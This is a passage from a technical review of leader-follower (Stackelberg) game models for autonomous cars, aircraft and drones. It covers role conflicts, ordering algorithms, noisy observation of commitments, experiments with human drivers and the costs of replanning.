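Their Stackelberg controller is the brute-force one from the first section, which tries every follower acceleration against each leader acceleration and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The engineer sets a role switch for each car, which determines whether the controller returns the leader's or the follower's acceleration. The method doesn't check that the two vehicles' switches are set to opposite roles.

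Kataria and colleagues first ran each case 100 times in a numerical simulation and averaged the results. They then connected the controller to a virtual model of the car to catch errors in its commands and coordinates, and finally ran it on the physical cars. The simulation had no sensing errors, so the repeated runs are probably more useful for measuring computing time than for judging how reliably a case ends well.

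| Roles | Result in simulation | Closest distance between centres in simulation | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader (Nash), equal start | Both stop | 2.804 m | Both stop |
| One leader, one follower | Leader crosses, follower yields | 1.262 m | Leader crosses, follower yields |
| Two leaders | One car reported as yielding | 0.023 m | Collision |
| Two followers | Not run | | Both stop |

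In Kataria and colleagues' simulated run with two leaders, their distance figure shows the vehicles' centres coming within 2.3 centimetres of each other. A one-tenth-scale car is roughly 40 centimetres long, so the bodies would have overlapped almost completely. The first car averaged 0.375 m/s, the same as when it led a car that gave way. If the second car did slow to a stop, as the paper reports, it did so far too late to avoid a collision. The paper nevertheless treats the simulated run as safe and attributes the crash on hardware to noisy estimates of position and speed, which can change the action the controller selects.

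Unless the distance is a misprint, two leaders also crashed in the simulation, even though each had exact data on the other's position and speed. They crashed because a leader's collision cost is calculated on the assumption that the other vehicle will make its best reply. Each car's calculation had the other braking, so the predicted cost of going stayed low for both.

The same collision cost does protect a leader when the other car has a clear advantage. In both simulation and hardware tests, a car set as leader gave way to one that kept a constant speed and ignored it. The role mattered again in hardware tests where the other car approached quickly and then braked. The leader went once the way was clear, but a car set as follower or running the Nash controller stayed where it was. The wrong role can therefore also leave a car stuck after its reason for waiting has gone.

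The slowest decision on the onboard computer took 0.7619 milliseconds, well within the 10 milliseconds between control steps. The Stackelberg controller averaged about 0.28 milliseconds and the Nash controller about 0.04. Kataria and colleagues report one outcome for each hardware case, so the tests show that two leaders can crash but not how often.

### Searching for the best order

A person or system with authority over all the vehicles can announce the order of play. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) consider an air traffic controller or robot fleet operator who wants the order with the lowest total cost. With $N$ vehicles there are $N!$ possible orders, which is 24 for four vehicles and 40,320 for eight.

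For any given order, the first vehicle plans its path as if it were alone, the second avoids the first, the third avoids the first two, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the result is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that no vehicle gains from a small change of plan. The most important condition is that followers are solely responsible for avoiding their leaders, so a leader gains nothing by anticipating them. Leading in this setting means being allowed to ignore every vehicle later in the order, which is much simpler than leading in Sadigh and colleagues' planner.

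Their algorithm, Branch and Play, avoids trying every order:

1. Fix only the first few places, for example by putting aircraft C first.
2. Let the remaining aircraft avoid C but ignore one another. This gives an optimistic total cost, because avoiding one another could only add to it.
3. If that cost is already higher than the cost of the best complete order found so far, discard every order that begins with C. With eight aircraft, this removes 5,040 orders at once.
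4. Otherwise, fix the next place and repeat.

If two of the unplaced aircraft wouldn't collide whichever goes first, the algorithm tries only one order for them. This extra rule halved the average computing time in tests.

Hu and colleagues simulated aircraft on collision courses, with 100 random starting positions for each number of aircraft. The table gives the average time until the last aircraft arrived and, in brackets, the share of runs that lasted longer than 55 seconds.

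| Aircraft | Branch and Play | First come, first served | Random order | Nash, no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.4 s (0%) | 25.8 s (1%) | 25.0 s (0%) | 44.5 s (36%) |
| 5 | 20.5 s (1%) | 29.3 s (6%) | 28.8 s (2%) | 48.3 s (64%) |
| 6 | 22.2 s (2%) | 31.8 s (9%) | 33.6 s (20%) | 50.9 s (96%) |

With four or five aircraft, a first-come, first-served order did no better than a random one. Both did far better than the Nash planner, which suggests that having some order matters more than having the best one. But the Nash results come from one approximate solver, and another might coordinate better. In one run with eight aircraft, the first-come, first-served order forced three of them to turn round and leave the zone, and the last one arrived after 34.5 seconds instead of 21.8.

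The same method guided six simulated quadrotors into a half circle around a moving one. They took 67 seconds on average over 20 trials, compared with 89 seconds with a random order. Hu and colleagues also ran it on four one-tenth-scale trucks, recomputing the order as the trucks moved. At a roundabout, the algorithm made a truck already on the roundabout yield to two about to enter. This breaks the usual traffic rule, but following it would have made both entering trucks wait.

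The proof that Branch and Play finds the best order assumes that the cost in the second step is never an overestimate. Hu and colleagues can't guarantee this because their fast planner finds only locally best paths. To compensate, they raise any later cost that falls below an earlier one, which may discard some good orders. The method also covers only vehicles whose sole concern with each other is avoiding a collision, and each vehicle has to send its planned path to those after it. Drivers on a public road can't know their place in the order if they receive no broadcast, and they may not accept being last even if they do know it.

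### A drone that leads by design

In some systems the follower has nothing to do until the leader acts. Song, Zhang and colleagues' *CoNav-UAV* (2026) pairs two drones to search a city for something described in a sentence or two. The high drone runs a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text. It looks for likely targets in overhead images, queues their coordinates, and decides where to search next and when to stop. The low drone flies to the first coordinates in the queue, using a forward-facing camera to avoid buildings.

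The low drone can't act as the leader by mistake, because the high drone sets its destination. The drones still have different objectives. The high drone's reward comes at the end of the mission and equals the share of targets reached, minus penalties for false targets, wasted searches, moving back and forth, and collisions. The low drone is rewarded for getting closer to its current destination and penalized for coming too near an obstacle. Song and colleagues penalize the high drone for collisions too, because they consider sending its partner to a dangerous place a scheduling error.

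In the textbook game, the follower plays its best response to every action of the leader. The low drone's neural network can't always do this, and it flies best to the kinds of destination it has practised. The best dispatches therefore depend on where the low drone can fly, and its best training depends on the dispatches. Song and colleagues improve the dispatches and the low drone in turn. After each mission, a model writes advice for the high drone, such as which landmarks to check, and stores it with a score for how well missions using it went. After each pass through the training missions, they retrain the low drone on the flights the high drone ordered.

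In the simulated test cities, a target counted as reached if the low drone came within 20 metres of it. In the city where the drones had trained, the best version of the pair reached 37.2% of targets 300 metres away, compared with 6.4% for the best rival system. At 100 metres, the figures were 40.6% and 25.9%. In two new cities, the pair beat every rival in five of six comparisons.

One experiment measured the effect of the leader's learning separately from that of the drones adapting to each other. With the smallest of the four models as leader, the success rate was 14.1% before any learning, 17.4% after the leader had learned alone, and 20.8% once each drone had adapted to the other. The last gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Performance also dipped after the high drone changed its dispatches, then recovered once the low drone had trained on them. Even when its role is undisputed,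 a leader can therefore do worse by changing its behavior faster than its follower can adjust.

### Learning who yields to whom

Vehicles can also learn to act in order. *Stackelberg Decision Transformer for Asynchronous Action Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduces STEER, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. STEER produces actions one agent at a time, as a language model produces a sentence word by word, with each word depending on those before it. Each agent therefore sees what its leaders have chosen before it acts. Through trial and error, followers learn to respond to the actions they see, and leaders learn how followers tend to react.

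In one test, two agents had to coordinate on one of two good outcomes, which gave each agent a reward of 10 or 8. If one agent aimed for the 10 and the other for the 8, both received a penalty. They could also choose a safe outcome worth 2. With a penalty of 100, STEER learned the best outcome in every run. With a penalty of 1,000, it did so in 72% of runs. Three methods without a Stackelberg structure never learned it at either penalty level. One of the three also has agents act in turn, but it doesn't use the earlier agents' actions when it estimates the value of the current situation.

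STEER ranks all agents in a single order by identification number "for simplicity" and leaves learning the order to future work. This order resolves role conflict completely as long as every agent uses it, but it does not depend on which car is closer to the merge. Each agent also needs to know its leaders' choices before it acts, which requires a central computer or communication.

*Beyond Self-Play* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a policy of this kind above a learned motion model to simulate traffic. The upper layer goes through the vehicles in an order supplied as an input and gives each one a manoeuvre, such as proceeding or yielding, and points to aim for. The lower layer turns these into steering and acceleration every tenth of a second. On a simulated road network in California with nearly 300 vehicles, the full design had 2.4 collisions per 1,000 kilometres, compared with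 3.3 when simple rules replaced the motion model and 4.8 when the motion model drove without the upper layer. The full design also had about half as many hard accelerations as the version with simple rules, at the same average speed. Removing the upper layer removes both the order and the strategic intentions, so the tests don't show how much the order contributes.

TSC, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, replaces the single order with local ones. It starts from how two vehicles' future paths weave around each other. From the viewpoint of vehicle $i$, the method measures how nearly the path of vehicle $j$ will cross its own from one side to the other, and calls the result the weaving distance $d_{ij}$. A small distance means a strong interaction. The probability that $i$ should yield to $j$ is

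$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau} + e^{-d_{ji}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability reacts to a difference in distance. If $d_{ij}$ is 0.5, $d_{ji}$ is 1.5 and $\tau$ is 1, the probability is 73%, so vehicle $i$ treats $j$ as a leader.

The future paths are available only in training, where they serve as labels for a network that learns to estimate the probabilities from what one vehicle can sense. In operation, each vehicle considers four neighbours, keeps the two with the highest probabilities, and treats those it will probably have to yield to as leaders, without communicating with them. During training, a second network predicts the leaders' next actions and uses these predictions to estimate how good the vehicle's situation is.

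Zhang and colleagues tested TSC with 20 vehicles on a cloverleaf interchange and with 8 in each of three other layouts. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a collision, including collisions with the edge of the road.

| Method | Cloverleaf | Weaving intersection | Merge | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSC | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| TSC with random priorities | 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.11 | 1.79 |
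| TSC without leader-follower learning | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 1.91 |
| TSC with all neighbours included | 1.00 | 2.92 | 0.97 | 1.87 |
| XP-MARL, where a central controller sets priorities | 0.22 | 1.66 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| SigmaRL, where all vehicles choose at once | 1.67 | 6.40 | 4.28 | 5.06 |

Comparing TSC with its own variants is the most useful, because only one part changes at a time. In three of the four layouts, random priorities led to more collisions than dropping the leader-follower learning, so a wrong priority order can be worse than having none. At the weaving intersection, the leader-follower learning made little difference (collisions in 0.99% of steps with it, 1.08% without), and ignoring less important neighbours had a much larger effect. Even TSC had a collision there in about 12 of the 1,200 steps of a one-minute run.

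TSC doesn't rule out role conflict. In the training data, the probabilities for each pair add up to one, and Zhang and colleagues removed short cycles like the one among the four cars at an intersection. In operation, however, each vehicle estimates the probabilities from its own sensors, so two vehicles could each calculate that the other should yield. This may be rare when all the vehicles run the same network, but a human driver in the same merge would not be running it.

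### Facts, conventions and guesses

The high drone is in fact the leader, because the low drone has no destination without it. Such dependence is uncommon on the road, and a car can't create it by designating itself the leader.

A convention lets two drivers agree on who leads even when nothing physical determines the order. The order that Hu and colleagues broadcast is a convention, as are STEER's identification numbers and the right-of-way rules in Li and colleagues' simulator. Any convention that everyone follows prevents the −10 outcome, and the aircraft tests suggest that even a poor one is far better than none. A convention fails when a driver doesn't know the rule, ignores it, or judges the situation differently.

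In a forced merge, human drivers usually have to guess who leads. Liu and Li's merging controller represents this uncertainty with beliefs about the roles, whereas Hang and colleagues' lane-changing car and Sadigh and colleagues' planner assume that the autonomous car leads. That assumption does little harm if other drivers nearly always give way, but in the merge game it is a mistake even if only one driver in six does not.

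Recordings of traffic could show how often the assumption holds. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) matches each type of game to a timing pattern that researchers can look for in recorded following, merging and crossing encounters. If both vehicles change their behaviour at about the same time, the encounter looks like a simultaneous game. If one changes first and the other afterwards, it looks like a sequential game, and it fits a leader-follower game if the second vehicle is responding to the first. Timing alone can't establish that response, because both drivers may be reacting to something else, such as brake lights further ahead. The merging car also has to choose its role before the encounter is under way, when this evidence doesn't yet exist.

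## Whether the follower sees the leader's plan and responds as predicted

Two drivers can agree on who leads and still not behave as a Stackelberg model predicts. Committing first helps the leader only if the follower sees the commitment and responds as the leader predicted. A driver already in the lane may see the merging car in a mirror for only a second or two, and may be distracted.

### A commitment seen through noise

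Stackelberg models usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) separates the two assumptions and finds that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tests this claim with a small game that also shows how the argument works. Payoffs are in Deutschmarks, with the leader's first. The experiment used neutral letters for the choices, and the descriptions in the table are only there to help the reader.

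| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both choose at once, the leader holds back, because that gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower stands firm, and the leader's payoff is 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own, the leader pushes, the follower gives way, and the leader's payoff is 4.80.

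Now suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's choice, and that one report in a hundred is wrong. In an equilibrium where the leader always pushes, the follower would be certain of this and would dismiss any report of holding back as an error. It would therefore give way whatever the report said, and the leader would do better by holding back and collecting 6.40. So pushing can't be part of an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The only such equilibrium left is the outcome of simultaneous play, which gives the leader 3.20. The same is true if only one report in a million is wrong.

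The car behind the bus in Hang and colleagues' game has the same problem. As leader, it stays in its lane, at a cost of 2, because the other driver will respond by speeding up. But a driver who is sure that the car will stay speeds up whatever they see in the mirror, and the car would then rather change lanes, at a cost of 1. With a noisy view, in the only pure-strategy equilibrium the car changes lanes and the other driver slows down, at a cost to the car of 3.

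The merge game is less fragile, because merge/yield is already a Nash equilibrium and remains one despite the noise. But wait/hold speed also remains an equilibrium. A lane driver convinced that the merging car will wait interprets a drift towards the line as a wobble and holds their speed. Making the merging car the leader therefore no longer determines which outcome occurs.

### The reply from mixed strategies

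Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only actions that are not random. If the players can randomise, the game always has another equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

In Huck and Müller's game, with a probability $\varepsilon$ of a wrong report, the leader pushes with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower always gives way after a report of pushing. After a report of holding back, the follower gives way with probability

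$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

This works because the leader now sometimes holds back. With 1% noise, a report of holding back is as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it and is willing to randomise, giving way after about 49% of such reports. This is just often enough to make the leader indifferent between pushing and holding back. The leader earns about 4.78, almost the full 4.80, and still earns 4.60 with 10% noise.

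There is also a mixed equilibrium close to the simultaneous outcome, so theorists need a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a selection theory that picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove the weaker result that, except for special payoffs, equilibria with small noise come close to at least one of the subgame perfect outcomes without noise. In a subgame perfect outcome, every player would reply optimally to every move.

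Looking also takes effort. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were invisible. A driver who is sure what the other car will do has no reason to check the mirror, and a car can't influence a driver who isn't looking. The paper also finds that the value of commitment returns if the players are noisily rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) keeps the players rational and lets the follower choose how precisely to observe the leader, with greater precision lowering its payoff more. The resulting contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of moving first.

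### What people did with noisy reports

Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play the game for five rounds, each keeping the same role but facing a new opponent every round. To add noise, the experimenters had a student draw a numbered chip from an urn and passed on the wrong report if certain numbers came up. Another 22 people played ten rounds with 10% noise.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders who pushed in the first round | Leaders who pushed in the last round |
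|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that leaders learn to hold back, but they learned to push, because followers treated reports of the leader's action as if they were the action itself. In the noisy games, followers stood firm after only 16 of 212 reports that the leader had pushed.

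The first column is less encouraging for an automated car. With 10% noise, most leaders held back until they had some experience of how followers responded. Drivers have years of practice at merging with one another, but someone meeting an unfamiliar automated car may be more like a player in the first round than one in the last. The laboratory follower also received a report of a finished choice, whereas a driver on the road sees only the beginning of a manoeuvre and has to guess the rest. Fisac and colleagues object to letting the modelled driver see the whole plan for this reason. Li and colleagues' maximin follower avoids the problem because it does not respond to the leader's current action.

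### Followers who learn from past encounters

A pedestrian who crosses the same street every day doesn't need to see an automated car's plan, because they can remember what such cars usually do. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of follower. The leader's strategy is fixed, as a car's software is between updates, but it may be a random mixture of actions. The follower estimates the mixture from how often the leader took each action in the past.

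In their example, a car with the right of way and a pedestrian at the kerb decide at the same moment. The car's payoff comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The pedestrian gets 2 for crossing in front of a stopped car and 1 for stepping out without waiting, which risks a fine. The car gets −8 if it has to make an emergency stop. If the car stops with probability $p$, the pedestrian's expected payoff from waiting is $2p$, so the pedestrian waits when $p$ is above one half. The car does best by stopping as rarely as it can while the pedestrian still waits, so it chooses a $p$ just above one half and gets about 1 on average.

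This assumes that the pedestrian knows $p$. After a single encounter, the pedestrian has seen the car either stop or proceed, each with probability about one half. If the car proceeded, the pedestrian steps out next time, and the car's expected payoff is −4. If it stopped, the pedestrian waits, and its expected payoff is 1. The average, −1.5, is worse than the 0 the car would get by always stopping.

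Karabag and colleagues call the shortfall the inferability gap. It is the leader's expected payoff when the follower knows the strategy, minus its expected payoff when the follower has to estimate it. For a noisily rational follower, the gap at encounter $k$ is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\, n \sqrt{m}\;\nu(x)}{4\sqrt{k-1}}, \qquad \nu(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}.$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions available to the leader and the follower, $\lambda$ is the follower's rationality parameter, and $x_i$ is the probability that the leader takes action $i$. Each player's payoffs are scaled so that the best and worst differ by 1. $\nu(x)$ measures how random the leader's choice is. It is zero for a leader who always takes the same action and about 0.71 for a car that stops half the time.

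The proof combines three facts. After $k-1$ observations, the average squared error of the follower's estimate is $\nu(x)^2/(k-1)$. A noisily rational follower's reply changes by at most a fixed multiple of the estimate's error, and the leader's payoff changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the reply. Multiplying the square root of the average squared error by these two constants gives the bound, which halves when the number of encounters quadruples.

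A fully rational follower is harder to plan for because their reply jumps at a threshold, as the pedestrian's does at one half. The bound is then $\nu(x)/\big(d(x)\sqrt{k-1}\big)$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from the leader's strategy to the nearest threshold. A leader who wants the highest payoff under full information has to play close to the threshold, where the follower is most likely to misjudge. Karabag and colleagues give a game in which the leader can earn almost 0.5, but a strategy that would earn within 0.01 of this still loses at least 0.01 to the follower's errors after 250 encounters.

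The bounds favour a predictable leader. If the car always takes the same action, the gap disappears after one observation. But deterministic software can still look random to a pedestrian, because its decisions may depend on exact distances and speeds that the pedestrian can't measure.

### Twenty-four drivers at a T-intersection

Karabag and colleagues then tested 24 people aged 19 to 31 in the CARLA driving simulator. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to turn left out of a side road while an automated car approached on the through road. Both roads had yield signs. Participants earned 2 points for stopping for the car and finishing the turn in time, 1 point for turning without stopping, and nothing if they took too long. The car's payoffs were the same as in the pedestrian example.

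The automated car stopped with a probability of 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Each participant met two of these six types, 15 times each, and estimated before every encounter how likely the car was to stop.

On average, people's estimates moved towards the true probability for most types of car. They moved quickly for the cars that stopped 10% or 90% of the time and varied more for the types in between. Most people first guessed 50% and then adjusted more slowly than the observations justified.

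If people had known the probabilities and responded optimally, the car that stopped 60% of the time would have had an average payoff of 0.8 per encounter, compared with 0.5 for the 75% car and 0.2 for the 90% car. In the experiment, the 60% car did worse than the other two, and its average payoff was negative. It would have done better by stopping every time. The cars that stopped less than half the time did better than the theory predicted, partly because participants tended to stop even when their own observations suggested they shouldn't.

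That last result is a problem for the model because it means people weren't best-responding even to what they had seen. The sample is small, with about eight people for each type of car, and the participants risked only points. But the study is one of the few in which real people responded to a leader whose strategy the experimenters had set, and the strategy that was best in theory did not perform best.

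### How reliable the other driver has to be

Suppose the lane driver sees the merging car clearly but doesn't always choose the best reply. If waiting is worth 1 in the merge game, merging is better only if the probability $P$ that the lane driver yields is above 11/13, or about 0.85. The probability that the lane driver holds speed must therefore be below about 15%, the same limit that applies when the merging car doubts its role, because the merging car's payoff is the same whether the lane driver holds speed by mistake or because they think they lead.

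For a noisily rational driver, the probability of yielding depends on the rationality parameter $\lambda$. Yielding is worth 11 more than holding speed when the car merges, so $P = 1/(1+e^{-11\lambda})$. Waiting is also worth less than 1 against such a driver, who sometimes brakes for a car that is waiting and leaves both with nothing. The two choices are equally good when

$$3 - \frac{13}{1+e^{11\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3\lambda}},$$

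which gives $\lambda \approx 0.135$. At that value the driver yields about 82% of the time and waiting is worth 0.60. Above it the car should merge, and below it the car should wait. Fisac and colleagues' upper game, which averages over a noisy driver's actions at every step, had a similar cut-off for overtaking.

The formula can make the car more willing to merge when a crash is worse, which matters for safety. Suppose the crash penalty for both cars rises from 10 to 100. The driver must now yield with a probability above 98% for merging to be worthwhile, which alone would make the car more careful. But the modelled driver also fears the crash more and makes the mistake less often, and the break-even value of $\lambda$ falls to about 0.037. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the car waits when the penalty is 10 and merges when it is 100.

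The noisily rational formula makes a mistake less likely when its consequences are worse for the driver. That is reasonable if drivers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but it is wrong for a driver who is looking at a phone and holds their speed regardless of the consequences. If 3% of drivers don't notice the merging car and the rest yield, and a successful merge has a payoff of 3, the expected payoff of merging is 2.61 when a crash has a payoff of −10 and −0.09 when a crash has a payoff of −100. A planner that models errors only through the noisily rational formula leaves out the drivers who don't notice.

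### Which model fits drivers at a real intersection

The value of $\lambda$ and the form of the model have to come from data on how people drive. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models using drone footage of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The footage covers 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points. The paper gives the number of extracted games as 12,526 in one place and about 23,000 in another.

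Each second, Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a game covering the next five seconds from the viewpoint of a car turning left or right. At the upper level each driver chose a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or proceeding with the turn, and at the lower level a trajectory to carry it out. The payoffs combined progress, distance from other vehicles and respect for pedestrians' right of way, with weights that they set by hand.

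The models of how drivers choose a manoeuvre fall into three families:

- **Non-strategic drivers** don't consider what others want. They are either optimists, who assume that others will do whatever suits them best, or pessimists, who choose the best worst case.
- **A mixed population** consists partly of these drivers and partly of drivers who respond to them.
- **Nash players with errors** usually choose an action from a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, but sometimes choose another, less often the more it costs them.

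In every model, the driver is non-strategic at the level of trajectories. The models differ in whether the driver is optimistic or pessimistic at this level, and in which trajectories the driver considers for each manoeuvre. In one version, the driver considers a single typical trajectory. Another adds the extremes that lane boundaries and speed limits allow, and a third adds random variations around the typical trajectory.

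The third family, the Nash models, fitted best for manoeuvres, and including the extremes gave the best fit for trajectories. The two models that combined these features scored best on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Sarkar and Czarnecki also estimated the models on 75% of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this 30 times. The Nash models again did better than the other two families, except for the one with a single typical trajectory, which predicted worst of all 25 models.

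This supports modelling the choice of manoeuvre as a game and handling trajectories more simply. It also suggests that the two layers need to share enough information. A planner that solves for an equilibrium over manoeuvres but represents each one by a single path does worse than a planner that models drivers as non-strategic, so it should consider a range of trajectories, including unlikely but physically possible ones.

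None of the 25 models let drivers reason strategically when they choose a trajectory, so the test doesn't show that drivers ignore each other's motives at that level. Sarkar and Czarnecki also didn't include a leader-follower model. Their Nash models measure a driver's error from the nearest equilibrium. In the merge game, a driver who yields to a merging car and one who holds speed while the merging car waits both play an equilibrium, so even if the models fit well, the merging car couldn't use them to tell which kind of driver it had met.

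How closely drivers matched the models' predictions depended more on the situation than on the choice of model. Drivers were much closer to the predictions while completing a right turn than while preparing for a left turn, and closer at a red or amber light than at a green one. When drivers accelerated or braked hard, a model that treats them as non-strategic optimists fitted better on average than any Nash model. This is a problem for a merging car, because an optimistic driver in the lane expects the merging car to make room. A single value of $\lambda$ for all drivers and situations would therefore be wrong much of the time.

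### Two people merging in a simulator

Recorded traffic doesn't show what a driver did with the pedals, and researchers can't choose the starting positions. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, avoided both problems by having two people drive at once. Nine pairs saw the road from above and controlled only their speed. The cars came out of a tunnel on course to collide where the two lanes joined, and neither had the right of way. Participants had to keep their initial speed if they could and avoid a crash, which led to a 20-second wait. Each pair drove 11 starting conditions ten times, for 990 merges in total, of which 28 ended in a collision.

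The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. Siebinga and colleagues calculated how far ahead each car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed, and each extra metre of this lead multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about three. In five of the ten conditions with an unequal start, the same driver went first in every merge without a collision, whichever pair was driving. When the start was equal, each driver went first about half the time, and the pairs took longest to settle who went first.

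Most drivers acted as soon as they had control, usually in compatible ways, with one speeding up while the other slowed down. They seem to have settled who would go first while watching the cars in the tunnel, before either could respond to the other. This doesn't fit a game in which the follower waits to see the leader's move, or one in which drivers have no idea which equilibrium to expect. It also gives reason to doubt that aggressive or cautious styles decide the outcome, as many of the payoff designs assume, unless the starting positions are close to even.

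Siebinga and colleagues also found that drivers chose an acceleration, kept it constant for a while and then changed it abruptly, so their speed traces were made of straight segments. A driver who continuously minimised the squared difference from a desired speed would produce smooth curves. The researchers conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working, and they advise caution in using game theory to predict drivers.

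That advice applies most to planners that predict the human's whole trajectory as an exact best response, such as Sadigh and colleagues'. It counts less against a game over a few options, because a driver who chose the best of a few constant accelerations once a second, as Li and colleagues' simulated drivers do, would also produce straight segments. The experiment had no steering or traffic rules, and each participant merged with the same partner 110 times, so getting to know the partner may explain some of the agreement over who went first.

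### Predicting a driver without a best response

The same group has since built a model that does not assume that players are rational. It builds on *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, which treats a merge as two drivers influencing each other instead of one reacting to the other. In Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, based on how it has been moving. Drivers change their plans only when the perceived risk of a collision passes a personal threshold, or when that risk has stayed low long enough to return to normal driving.

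Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the 18 participants and simulated the same 990 merges. The simulations had 29 collisions, and the participants had 28. The average gap between the cars at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the simulations and 4.5 metres for the participants. The model also reproduced the straight segments in the speed traces. But the comparison uses the same data as the fit, and Siebinga and colleagues set ten other parameters by hand, so the agreement doesn't show how well the model would predict a new driver.

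The thresholds capture a difference between drivers that the merge game leaves out. In one pair, the left driver did nearly all the braking and accelerating while the right driver barely changed speed. The model accounts for this with a higher threshold for the right driver, about 0.63 compared with 0.49 for the left. A merging car that relied on the right driver to make room would probably have had to yield itself, even though yielding might have been the right driver's best response.

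The model can also produce stand-offs that people avoid. In two of ten runs of one condition, a simulated driver began to accelerate, then switched to braking just as the other driver was braking in response to the acceleration, and had to stop completely. No human driver stopped completely in any of the merges. A car that relied on the model to anticipate other drivers could therefore predict stand-offs that real drivers would resolve.

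Broaddus and colleagues' linear rule for drivers near an automated car doesn't solve for a best response either. A planner can therefore learn how drivers react to its behaviour without assuming that they know its plan or choose the best reply.

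## What a wrong model of the follower costs when the car replans

Whether or not a planner assumes that drivers are rational, it needs parameters for each driver it encounters, such as how much that driver minds braking. The car has to estimate these from a few seconds of the driver's motion, and it replans many times in those seconds. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues showed that a more accurate estimate doesn't always give a Stackelberg leader a better result, for a reason linked to time inconsistency.

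### Why the leader abandons its own plan

In their open-loop example, the leader and the follower both want to bring a number $x$ to zero. It could stand for the error in the gap between two cars, which either driver can correct and each would rather leave to the other. Without any effort, $x$ grows by 70% at each of five steps:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.7\,x_t + 1.4\,u_{L,t} + 0.5\,u_{F,t}, \qquad x_0 = 7.6.$$

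Each player's cost is the sum of $Q x_t^2 + R u_t^2$ over the steps, plus $Q x_5^2$ at the end. The leader has $Q = 16$ and $R = 17$, and the follower has $Q = 7$ and $R = 19$.

The leader's best plan is to apply efforts of −4.6, −0.86, 0.06, 0.19 and 0.12. The last three push $x$ slightly away from zero. They work as a threat, because a follower who expects no help later corrects more of the error early, here with efforts of −7.53, −4.14 and −2.29. By step 3, $x$ is down to 1.22. If the leader then solves the game again for the remaining steps, its best efforts are −1.06 and −0.3, which do help the follower. From that point on, the leader's cost is about 203 under the first plan and 50.72 under the new one.

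The original plan is therefore time-inconsistent. A leader that never replans carries out its threat even though this worsens its own outcome, but a car that uses MPC drops the threat at the next update, after the other driver has already responded to it.

### A wrong model that costs the leader less

Suppose the leader wrongly believes that the follower has $Q = 8$ and $R = 9$, which makes the follower's cost of effort about half its true value. The leader expects more help and starts with −2.28 instead of −4.6. The real follower, who knows the leader's whole plan, makes up for this with a first effort of −13.43 instead of −7.53. At step 3 the leader solves the game again with the same wrong model.

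| Leader's cost | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 2, before the update | 1,443.18 | 1,227.72 |
| Steps 3 to 5, after the update | 50.72 | 162.88 |
| Total | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |
| Total if the leader never replanned | about 1,646 | about 1,925 |

The last row follows from the controls that Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues published. Without replanning, the leader does better with the true model, as the definition of the equilibrium requires. With replanning, the wrong model lowers the leader's cost by 7%, because it reduces the cost in the first three steps by more than it raises it afterwards.

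This raises the follower's own cost from about 1,985 to about 5,410, as calculated from the same published controls. The leader's saving also depends on the follower seeing each announced plan, which a real driver can't do, and believing it even when the leader will soon drop it.

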